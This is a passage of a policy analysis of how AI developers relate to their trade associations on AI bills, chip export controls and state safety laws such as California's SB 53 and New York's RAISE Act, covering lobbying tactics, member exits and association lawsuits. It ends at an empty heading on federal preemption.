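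The association had no public member list, but this didn't protect its members. Journalists even questioned companies that said they had never joined or had left years earlier. Deniability failed because the position was shocking enough that reporters went looking for members, and because a company could quickly show that it disagreed by leaving. Few positions on AI bills are likely to cause that much outrage. The Center for Political Accountability's *Maintaining an Ethical Compass in Turbulent Times* (2026) goes further, arguing that trade association activity no longer protects companies adequately and that spending through outside groups exposes them to outcomes they can't control. The German case supports this for a scandal, but Toenshoff's experiment suggests that customers tolerate lobbying that is more routine.

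### How far this applies to AI

Chatbot users can quickly punish a company for what it does in its own name. In late February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen safeguards on military use of its model Claude, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent on 28 February, according to Sensor Tower data in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country, although Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

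That dispute was about a contract, not a bill, but it shows that the switching in Toenshoff's experiment can happen with real AI products. It also suggests that developers could benefit when an association shields them from blame, since people can easily change chatbots but would find it nearly impossible to avoid every company in TechNet.

Users also need to care about the policy. Most people in the airline survey were worried about climate change and supported the proposals. Among those who were less worried, news of one airline's hostile lobbying moved choices by about 11 points, compared with 32 points among the rest. Many AI bills deal with audit duties or preemption (federal law overriding state law), and most users probably have no firm opinion on these. Lobbying on such bills would probably have an effect closer to 11 points, or smaller still. Lobbying on child safety is more likely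 to produce a strong reaction.

Much of the AI industry's revenue comes from other businesses, which may want the same policies as the lobbyists. An employer that screens job applicants with AI is unlikely to leave its supplier for opposing a law that would make the screening more expensive. Like Bosch, a developer that sells mainly to such businesses has little reason to use an association to hide its lobbying from customers.

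Blame from staff may matter more than blame from customers, because AI researchers are hard to replace, can move to a rival, and understand the policies better than most users do. Toenshoff's theory covers both groups, but the experiment did not test employees. Employees can also ask their managers what the company told its association, so spreading the blame may work less well on them. A company may prefer to leave the association instead. Anthropic quit ITI in September 2026 in a dispute over chips and national security (Curi 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*).

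Members have an even harder time hiding their views from officials. A legislator who hears from TechNet can ask OpenAI or Google whether it agrees, and will notice if the company avoids the question. An association may still protect its members from retaliation, which Guedhami and colleagues propose as one motive for secrecy. A government can cancel one company's contract fairly easily, but would find it much harder to punish all of TechNet's members for a letter that TechNet signed.

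## Who decides what an association says?

Whether OpenAI agrees with a letter from its trade association depends on how the association wrote it. OpenAI may have drafted the letter, asked for changes, lost an argument over it or ignored it. Associations seldom publish the drafts or committee minutes that would show which of these happened.

An association's board normally has the final legal say over its positions, but it meets only occasionally, so policy committees and paid staff settle most of them. Members' lobbyists and lawyers sit on the committees, while the staff write the letters and testify. The US Chamber of Commerce has often told Congress that more than 1,000 business people help develop its positions through committees, subcommittees and task forces. A large company can put someone on every committee that matters to it, but a start-up usually can't and often trusts the association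 to look after its interests.

The technology groups give their members different amounts of formal power. Some BSA members have their top lawyers on its board. ITI (2025) told congressional leaders that it was "a consensus-driven organization" and that its letter, written for 80 member companies, gave their collective opinion rather than any one company's position. In many organisations, consensus means that staff look for wording most members can accept and go ahead unless someone objects strongly enough to stop them. This gives staff considerable discretion, because they judge how serious an objection is.

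NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress leave even more to their staff, since the companies that fund them have no vote. Those companies still have influence because the groups need them to renew their support each year. Even without hearing from a large funder, a chief executive who wants to keep it will consider its likely reaction before taking a position.

Dues can also buy formal power. The Linux Foundation, a 501(c)(6) that supports open-source software, sells platinum, gold and silver memberships. Platinum members appoint their own directors, while gold and silver members can only elect directors as a group.

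Payments on top of dues can matter more than any of these rules. In 2009, the health insurers' trade association gave the US Chamber of Commerce $86.2 million, which helped pay for the Chamber's campaign against the health care bill then before Congress. The insurers were publicly supporting reform at the time, and the payment became public only when Bloomberg reported it the following year.

### How one member moves the position

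If an association's position is an effort-weighted average of its members' wishes, one member's influence is easy to calculate. Effort here covers staff time, expertise, money and pressure on the association's leaders. If member 1 wants position x1 and puts in effort e1, and so on, the association's position is

P = (e1x1 + e2x2 + …) / (e1 + e2 + …)

Suppose an association with four members is deciding what to say about a bill. On a scale of positions, 0 means killing the bill and 100 means passing it as written.

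| Member | Position it wants | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 90 | 3 |
| Chip maker | 10 | 4 |
| Cloud provider | 30 | 2 |
| Software company | 50 | 1 |

The weighted total is 270 + 40 + 60 + 50 = 420 and the total effort is 10, so the association's position is 42. It might ask for amendments. If the AI developer stops taking part, the total falls to 150 and the effort to 7, which lowers the position to about 21, and the association might ask legislators to drop the bill. If the software company had stopped instead, the position would have moved by less than one point.

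When a member withdraws, the association's position moves away from the member's by w/(1 − w) times the gap between them, where w is the member's share of the total effort. The developer supplied 0.3 of the effort and stood 48 points from the association, so its withdrawal moves the position by 0.3/0.7 × 48, or about 21 points. Members that supply more of the effort and disagree more with the association therefore lose more by withdrawing.

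The developer could instead double its effort, which would raise the association's position to about 53. It could also exaggerate and ask for 100, but this would gain it only three points. If it remains a member but stops sending anyone to meetings, the association's position falls to 21, as it would if the developer resigned, but its dues still help pay for the campaign.

Real associations don't always compromise between their members' positions. If ITI required every member to agree, the developer could block any letter against the bill, and its departure would leave the others free to send one. In a group where staff decide, a member's effort matters only to the extent that staff want to keep that member. Even so, the Chamber of Progress took a harder line on age verification after Meta left, which fits the example. Meta's departure removed a funder that would have objected, though it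 may not have caused the change.

### What a dissenting member can do

Arguing inside the association is the easiest response, and it works best before a committee has agreed on a draft. It can still fail, as it did for Meta at CCIA over age verification.

A member that loses the argument can still ask the association to leave one bill out of its letter, seek an exemption for the member's products, or state that the member took no part. Associations sometimes include such a statement in a footnote to a court brief. ITI's footnote, that its letter was not the position of any one company, is much weaker because it applies equally to every member, so a legislator can't tell from it whether anyone objected.

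Many members that disagree with their association will say nothing. This avoids conflict with other members but lets the association count the silent members as supporters. Meta's website has a standing disclaimer, quoted by Pluribus News, that "we do not always agree with every policy or position" of the groups it supports. The disclaimer would be more informative if it named the policies Meta disagrees with.

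A member that contradicts the association in public does more damage to the association's lobbying, because the association can no longer claim to speak for the whole industry. The member may have to repeat its position to every legislator who received the association's letter. It also risks annoying companies whose help it will want on the next bill.

Threatening to withhold dues gives most members little leverage. ITI has 80 members, so the average member pays only 1.25 percent of total dues. A few of the largest members acting together could seriously damage the budget. Refusing to pay for a special campaign may be more effective than withholding dues, since the association might not be able to run the campaign without the extra money.

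The last option is to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to go, so it loses those most likely to demand improvement. A company can strengthen its arguments inside an association by threatening to leave, but it can no longer make them there once it has left.

### Anthropic leaves ITI

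Anthropic resigned from ITI over exports of AI chips, a subject on which ITI had taken a side at least a year earlier. In its 2025 letter, ITI opposed the then-current version of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to track the chips they export. It argued that Chinese chipmakers would be able to sell their own products as tracking-free and asked Congress to study the technology first. ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published the week before a House committee took up the bill, warned that a mandate would make foreign customers suspect growing US government control over American AI technology.

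The committee still passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, two months after it passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports both. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences to sell advanced chips to adversary countries. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would put all three into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The White House was still opposed in August, according to Semafor.

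On 3 September 2026, ITI wrote to the Senate and House Armed Services Committees and asked them to remove all three bills. It argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets and called the 18-month review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". Anthropic supported the bills. Five days after the letter, Curi reported that Anthropic was ending its membership over ITI's efforts to block them.

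ITI did not dispute Anthropic's reason for leaving. Its spokesperson attributed the departure to "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the bills should not go forward in the defence bill, and added that "our membership is aligned". The consensus can't have been unanimous, because Anthropic, the only publicly known dissenter, had just resigned over it.

Nvidia, Google and OpenAI were also members. Nvidia makes the chips, so it had an obvious reason to oppose the bills. Anthropic buys chips and competes for them with Chinese AI developers, so it had a commercial reason to support the bills as well as the national security reasons the bills' supporters give. OpenAI is in a similar commercial position, but ITI's statement doesn't show whether OpenAI pressed for the letter, disliked it or let it go out without comment.

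So far, ITI has not got what it asked for. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval congressional leaders needed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. In the version Faisal described, the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had yet to pass the final defence bill.

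Anthropic's resignation probably had little to do with this. Senators had put the bills into their package before ITI sent its letter. Support then grew in November after allegations involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also linked the push in Congress to the scandal.

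Nvidia's position may also have changed. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks accused Huang of now supporting the kind of measure that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a year earlier. If Banks is right, ITI's letter no longer matches the public position of Nvidia, the member with the most at stake.

Anthropic gave up an ally when it left ITI, which had joined other associations in a statement on Anthropic's case against the Department of War. But Anthropic could still get help elsewhere. On 25 September, CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) criticised a federal appeals court's ruling that the Pentagon had enough basis for its action against Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic belongs to CCIA, because an association can take up a non-member's case.

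Anthropic had also joined TechNet, which objected to a California AI safety bill that Anthropic endorsed. Curi did not report that Anthropic had left TechNet. If Anthropic is still a member, it doesn't leave every association that opposes a bill it supports. It may have cared more about chip exports than about other disagreements, or found TechNet's work in the states too useful to give up.

### What earlier exits changed

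The US Chamber of Commerce lost several well-known members over climate policy in 2009. It was fighting limits on greenhouse gases, and one of its officials had called for a public trial of climate science. The utilities Pacific Gas and Electric, PNM Resources and Exelon announced they were leaving, and Apple followed. Nike remained a member but gave up its board seat, complaining that the Chamber had not represented the range of views among its directors.

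The Chamber kept fighting federal climate policy and went to court against the regulation of greenhouse gases. The climate bill before Congress died in the Senate in 2010. The Chamber didn't endorse a market-based approach to cutting emissions until 2021, when Joe Biden was taking office and many large companies had adopted their own climate targets. The companies that left in 2009 had drawn attention to the Chamber's position, but they could no longer argue against it as members.

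Departures from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) had a quicker effect, at least at first. ALEC brings companies and state legislators together to write model bills, and is not a trade association. Its bills included "stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to use deadly force in self-defence. After the killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager in Florida, campaigners pressed ALEC's corporate members to leave in 2012. Coca-Cola, Kraft and McDonald's were among those that left. Within weeks ALEC closed the task force that had handled its gun and voter identification bills, though the laws that states had already passed stayed in force.

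Google left ALEC in 2014 over climate change. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the group was "literally lying" about it, and other technology companies left too. ALEC blamed pressure from left-leaning campaigners and continued its work on energy policy. Google's break with ALEC was incomplete, because Google still supports NetChoice, which advertises an award from ALEC.

The number of companies leaving at once probably mattered in 2012, but so did the subject. ALEC could give up gun laws without losing much corporate support, because few of its corporate members had a business interest in them. The Chamber's coal and oil members cared strongly about climate policy and stayed when Apple left. ITI is closer to the Chamber in this respect, since its members still include chip companies, and export rules determine where those companies can sell.

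## What do associations do to win a policy fight?

ITI asked Congress to drop the chip bills when senators already planned to put them in the defence bill. Associations usually try to start earlier, because a sponsor can change a definition more easily before colleagues have voted on it. Some supply model bills for legislators to introduce. They then follow a bill through hearings and votes to the governor's desk, and sometimes into court.

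### Comments and testimony

At the hearing stage, an association may support a bill, oppose it, or "oppose unless amended", meaning it will fight the bill unless the sponsor makes specific changes. In February 2026, CCIA (2026) sent written comments to New York legislators before a hearing on S 9051, a bill on AI chatbots. It argued that the bill's definitions would also cover AI tutors, language apps and research tools. It also objected to a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations.

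The US Chamber of Commerce raised both objections again in New York City, where the council held a hearing on ten AI proposals on 5 October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026) discussed most of the proposals for the Chamber in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*.

| Proposals | Subject | The Chamber's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Outside validation before anyone may market, sell or deploy an AI system | Limit it to defined high-risk uses, and require risk assessments and documentation instead of approval |
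| 2599 and 2603 | Chatbots and disclosure | The rules could cover routine software and customer service tools |
| 2600 and 2605 | Private lawsuits and bounties for whistleblowers | Opposed |
| 2601 and 504 | Reports of AI incidents, and deepfakes | Supports the aims, but wants time to verify incidents and deepfake rules limited to actual harms |

Tomkowitz also supported city emergency planning and protection for workers who report public safety concerns in good faith. The Chamber was thus willing to accept proposals that would cost most businesses little, but it resisted those that would let an outsider delay a product or sue over it.

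New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, so Tomkowitz suggested that the council consider whether it needed its own bills. In the same testimony, Tomkowitz warned that small businesses were worried about a patchwork of state AI laws. The Chamber was using state law as a reason for the city not to legislate while also treating it as part of what worried small businesses.

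### Joint letters and lists of supporters

Joint letters and lists of supporters are meant to show legislators that many organisations agree. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries but is undated and does not name the provision they supported. The provision was probably the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, tried to include in the 2025 budget bill. The entries are consistent with this, as they include technology groups, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

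Google and Meta appear on the list under their own names. In 2025 both also supported ITI, NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber, which have their own entries, so each company is connected to at least five of the 41 entries. Another entry is "Nearly 200 state and local Chambers of Commerce", although local chambers are among the US Chamber's members.

Amazon isn't named, but it supported ITI that year, so its own view of the provision is unclear.

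The list shows some support from outside the technology industry. It includes groups for landlords, retailers, meat companies and oil producers, most of whose members would use AI rather than develop it. A senator could have judged the breadth of support better by counting industries than by counting entries. If the list concerned the moratorium, it didn't help much, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure in July 2025.

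### Trips and briefings for staff

Congressional aides do much of the work on a bill, so industry groups try to reach them directly. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a charity whose parent organisation is ITI, flew House aides to Austin, Texas, for three days. A dozen aides went, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026), a June investigation by the news site Sludge.

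Ten aides actually went, according to the ITI Institute's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026). The institute had invited more than 70 and twelve accepted, but two did not attend. One was Representative Valerie Foushee's legislative director, whom Shaw had counted among the travellers. Those who went included three lawyers from the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees AI; an adviser to the House majority whip, Tom Emmer; and the legislative director for Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI task force.

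They met policy staff from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Waymo, Google's sister company, and ITI's general counsel spoke at the first dinner. The final agenda also included visits to an Amazon warehouse, a chip equipment factory, a university supercomputer centre and a baseball stadium (with no game scheduled). Some of the speakers were engineers, operations managers and university researchers rather than lobbyists.

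The institute stated that it alone had planned, organised and paid for the trip. This statement doesn't rule out company support for the institute's general budget. Companies also provided briefings and access to their sites during the trip. Lin, one of the committee lawyers, disclosed about $1,774 in travel, hotel and meal costs (Lin, 2026). Aides must justify a second night's lodging if a trip's sponsor employs a federal lobbyist, which gives a lobbying association a reason to run trips through a separate charity.

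A week after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would require large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and bar states from enacting new AI regulations for three years. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft.

The timing is only weak evidence that the trip influenced the draft, because a text that long takes far more than a week to write. The institute had invited two of Obernolte's aides, but neither was on the list of participants. The trip could have more influence on later changes to the bill, because lawyers from the committee that oversees AI attended.

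The institute's filing described the trip as educational, with no recreational activities. The House Ethics Committee approved Lin's participation in advance. Lin had told the committee that hearing from companies about uses of AI would inform the committee's legislative work.

Other groups run similar trips. The Innovative Future Collective has sent House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, Moore (2026) reported in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*. Lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz are among those involved in the group. Google and Amazon partly fund it, according to Sludge (2026), and it too calls its trips educational.

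### Research, advertising and veto requests

Associations also commission or produce research that they can quote to legislators. In a warning about small businesses, for example, Tomkowitz cited the Chamber's own 2026 report as evidence that most of those in New York were concerned. That figure may be accurate, but it measures concern and can't be used to estimate what any of the ten city proposals would cost.

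Some advertising is aimed at people who work in politics rather than at voters. Demand Progress' *For Saudi Arabia data centers are the new oil* (2025) reproduces a policy newsletter with an advertisement from its sponsor, Don't Break What Works, which the advertisement identified as a CCIA project. The advertisement urged Congress to reject "legislation that breaks what works and puts users at risk". It appeared just before an item on Saudi Arabia's AI deals, but wasn't specifically about AI. The AI Alliance has advertised directly against an AI bill, New York's RAISE Act.

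After a legislature passes a bill, an association can still ask the governor to veto it. The association then has only one person to persuade, and legislators usually need a two-thirds majority to override a veto. NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a letter urging Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, to veto House Bill 2094, which would have regulated high-risk AI systems. Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, though the letter may not have changed the outcome, since he had objections of his own.

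### How an association can sue for its members

If a bill becomes law, an association can ask a court to block it. Plaintiffs must normally assert their own rights, but an association can assert its members' rights if it passes a three-part test. The test takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Comm'n* (1977):

1. Its members would have been able to sue on their own.
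2. The interests it wants to protect are relevant to its purpose.
3. Neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part in the case.

North Carolina had banned state quality grades on closed containers of apples. Washington State's grading system was stricter than the federal one, and some of its growers were paying 5 to 15 cents per container to cover up their grades. The state's apple commission sued on their behalf. The growers were losing money, so they could have sued on their own, and the commission existed to protect the apple market. The Court could decide whether the ban was constitutional, and stop it, without examining each grower's business. If the growers had wanted compensation, a court would have needed evidence of each one's losses, and the commission probably could not have sued without them.

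Members of a technology association can stay out of a case if a law is unconstitutional in the same way for all of them, because one court order against the state protects them all. NetChoice can then challenge a child safety law in its own name instead of Meta's.

An association can also sue when only some of its members want the lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *Defendant's Supplemental Brief* (2024) notes that NetChoice claimed only that "some NetChoice members" could sue in their own right. In October 2025, CCIA sued over a Texas law requiring proof of age to download apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Phone App Age Restrictions Face Federal Challenges* (2025). Apple opposed the law and belongs to CCIA but not to NetChoice, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback from big techs legal*. CCIA was suing on behalf of some members to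 block a policy that Meta, another member, wanted.

### When members have to sue for themselves

NetChoice had difficulty with the third part of the test in California. A 2024 state law restricted personalised social media feeds for minors who lacked a parent's consent, and NetChoice sued on free speech grounds. NetChoice (2024) argued that the court could decide its claims without making individual members parties to the case.

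The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed about the feeds. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) explained that a feed that carries out a company's editorial choices is more likely to count as protected speech than one that only responds to users' behaviour. The court would have to examine how each member's algorithm worked. NetChoice had named six platforms that it thought the law covered, but had described in detail how only three operated: YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

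NetChoice won on one point, its challenge to a rule against showing minors how many likes a post had received. In November 2025, two months after the ruling, Meta, TikTok and Google, whose names the association had until then kept off the case, filed their own challenges to the feed restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025).

Still, the lawsuit gave the companies more time, because the Ninth Circuit had barred California from enforcing any part of the law while it considered the appeal.

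### NetChoice's and CCIA's record

NetChoice listed 27 cases on its website in November 2026, four of them brought with CCIA. That month it sued New York over mandatory warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It then challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law on children's use of the internet, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026).

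The results have been mixed. CCIA's *2025 State Landscape Online Safety* (2025) reported "some strong wins" but also several losses. In November 2025, an appeals court let Florida enforce age checks and parental consent rules while the case continued. The Supreme Court also declined to block a Mississippi age verification law.

NetChoice did better in several cases in 2026. NetChoice's *Litigation Center* reports that an appeals court kept the central part of a Texas online safety law blocked and that a judge blocked an Arkansas law. Another appeals court threw out a ruling that refused to block Tennessee's age verification law. In June, NetChoice lost an appeal over Ohio's parental consent law, a decision that Masnick and Gellis attributed in *Netchoice stories* to moral panic about social media. The court then put the decision on hold while NetChoice sought Supreme Court review.

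Neither association appears to have challenged an AI or chatbot law by early December 2026. None of the 27 cases on NetChoice's list is labelled as such a challenge, and they mostly concern social media, age checks, online marketplaces and taxes. xAI sued in its own name when it challenged Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. NetChoice publicly praised the lawsuit. Associations can also support a member's case with a brief, as NetChoice did for Anthropic in a copyright dispute with Concord Music Group.

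The California ruling suggests one reason an association might hesitate to sue over AI. Whether a chatbot's answers count as the developer's own speech could depend on how the company trained and instructed the model, so courts might want evidence from each developer. An association would find it easier to challenge a law that made every chatbot display the same warning, because all its members would have to display the same words.

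## Where do AI developers and their associations disagree on safety laws?

In September 2025, Anthropic urged California's legislature to pass SB 53, a bill on the safety of frontier models. TechNet, which Anthropic had joined by the summer of 2024, told the legislature it would oppose the bill unless the sponsor amended it. This is a position gap, a difference between a company's stated position on a policy and its association's. A gap exists only if the company belonged to the association at the time and both were commenting on roughly the same text. Some of the best-known disagreements over AI safety laws don't meet one of these conditions.

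### California's two bills

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to give "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause a catastrophe and to keep the ability to shut them down. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that TechNet opposed SB 1047 while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were members.

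Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047 in their own names. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. OpenAI took no public position until August 2024, when it opposed the bill and said the federal government should deal with serious AI risks. Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was extensively changed. It wanted less enforcement before harm occurred, and liability for a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. After amendments, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

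SB 53 is much narrower and makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, shows that the Chamber of Progress already opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and a coalition of technology groups opposed it unless amended. The committee's summary did not mention Anthropic among the supporters.

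Legislators later dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest duties on developers from $100 million to $500 million. The same committee's updated analysis, *SB 53* (11 September 2025), includes Anthropic's letter of support and a joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. The associations welcomed the amendments but still objected to several provisions that Anthropic praised.

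| Provision of SB 53 | Anthropic | CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | In favour, to spare smaller companies | Against, because small developers can also build dangerous models |
| Confidential summaries of risks from models used internally | In favour | Reports every three months are unnecessary, and the information could leak |
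| Incident reports within 15 days | In favour | Developers need more flexibility while they investigate |
| Whistleblower protections | In favour | Existing law is enough |
| Fines of up to $1 million | In favour of monetary penalties | Excessive for paperwork errors; companies should get at least 60 days to fix a violation |

TechNet's objection to the revenue threshold is surprising because many of its members are start-ups, and removing the threshold would have extended the strictest duties to any small company that trained a powerful enough model. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Anthropic therefore had less to lose than a company that would have had to change its practices, and it could gain if the law stopped rivals from cutting back on safety.

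Anthropic was the only large AI developer to register a position with the committee. OpenAI criticised the bill in its own letter, and Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it. The registered opponents included a "Business Software Association", presumably BSA, whose members included OpenAI and Microsoft. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The Chamber of Progress's position may have been out of date for this reason, but those of CCIA and TechNet were not, because their letter discussed the amended text.

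### The AI Alliance and New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 (Zeff, 2025, *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*). The version it passed barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Fines could reach $30 million for repeat violations.

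The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA, CCIA and others had written to legislative leaders a month earlier. They objected to making developers address possible harms before releasing a model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025).

The AI Alliance (2025) followed on 10 June with a statement to the leaders of both chambers, which argued that the bill would amount to a ban on releasing large open-source models in New York. Once a developer gives its model away, other people decide how to use it, so the developer can't foresee or prevent every misuse. The Alliance expected developers to respond by barring New York companies from using their free models. Start-ups would then have to pay for a model or settle for an outdated one.

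The argument about control has some merit, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But that is also a reason to check the model before releasing it, as the bill required. The Alliance also said that the bill's threshold, which was based on the amount of computing used in training, was a poor measure of risk because smaller models were catching up with the largest ones. This supports finding a better threshold, and possibly covering more models, more than it supports rejecting the bill.

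On 23 November, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the Alliance began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". It claimed that the law would slow down a technology sector supporting 400,000 jobs in New York, and mentioned openness only briefly. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, estimates from Meta's advertising database that the campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

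Field listed Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle, Uber and other companies among the Alliance's members. The list also included nine universities or engineering schools: New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, Penn Engineering and Yale Engineering. The Verge asked the schools whether they knew they had become part of a campaign against the bill. Eight did not respond. Northeastern responded but provided no comment before publication.

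The universities' silence doesn't show whether they knew about the Alliance's campaign. Cornell, Dartmouth, Notre Dame and Yale joined when the Alliance launched as a community for open AI research, before it had opposed any of these state bills. But it publicly criticised SB 1047 in May 2024 and later supported a veto, so a university that followed its work could have noticed that it lobbied. Several of the universities had partnerships with or funding from OpenAI or Anthropic. These ties probably don't explain the campaign, because Field did not list either company as an Alliance member.

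The Alliance's wording makes it harder to tell whose position a statement represents. Its statement on the possible veto of SB 1047 was written as if from "members of the AI Alliance", but only the Alliance signed it. In the RAISE statement, it claimed to represent model providers, developers, academic experts and nonprofits, and signed as "The AI Alliance Association". Field described the Alliance as a nonprofit partnered with a trade association. A legislator could easily have assumed that Cornell and New York University opposed the bill, though neither had signed anything.

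*New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewritten version that Hochul signed on 19 December as closely aligned with California's law. A person familiar with the negotiations told Axios that the rewrite removed both the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and a requirement for detailed safety standards (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The changes removed much of what the Alliance had objected to, but many other groups had also lobbied, so the changes don't show how much the advertisements mattered.

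The largest developers said little in public about New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, complained that the bill was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk, but its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, replied that he had designed it to exclude those companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond to questions from TechCrunch. But Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

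### Outside evaluators in Massachusetts

Massachusetts legislators revived a proposal for outside audits in 2026. The first version would have made large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2027, to check that they were complying with the law. On 1 July, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) (2026) wrote to oppose it. They argued that AI auditors had no recognised standards or licences, and asked the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. They also warned about costs for small businesses and start-ups, though the audits would apply only to large developers.

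California's legislators anticipated a shortage of auditors and gave the auditing industry until 2030 to grow, but later dropped the audit requirement. The shortage is a weaker objection now that Illinois has passed a law requiring annual third-party audits, because developers will have to find auditors anyway.

The Massachusetts Senate then went much further with *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment of 23 July that would require each large developer to publish a report on the catastrophic risks its models pose. Independent evaluators would also assess those risks at least every 120 days. They would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt a model's development.

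Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that frequent evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google also disagreed with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

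OpenAI and CCIA both opposed stricter rules in Massachusetts, but OpenAI's position was milder on audits. It asked the state to follow Illinois, which already required annual audits, while CCIA had called them premature. A legislator who wanted a compromise could therefore have got further with OpenAI.

This dispute is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI developers disagree with their own associations, because Anthropic is not known to belong to CCIA. CCIA and SIIA also wrote their July letters before the Senate added the 120-day evaluations, so the letters don't address them. Both associations had already objected to annual audits, so they would probably oppose the evaluations too.

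The Massachusetts House version of the bill has no frontier AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a final text (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). In a letter, the Massachusetts High Technology Council urged them to reject provisions that would make the state "a regulatory outlier" (MHTC, 2026).

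### Federal preemption

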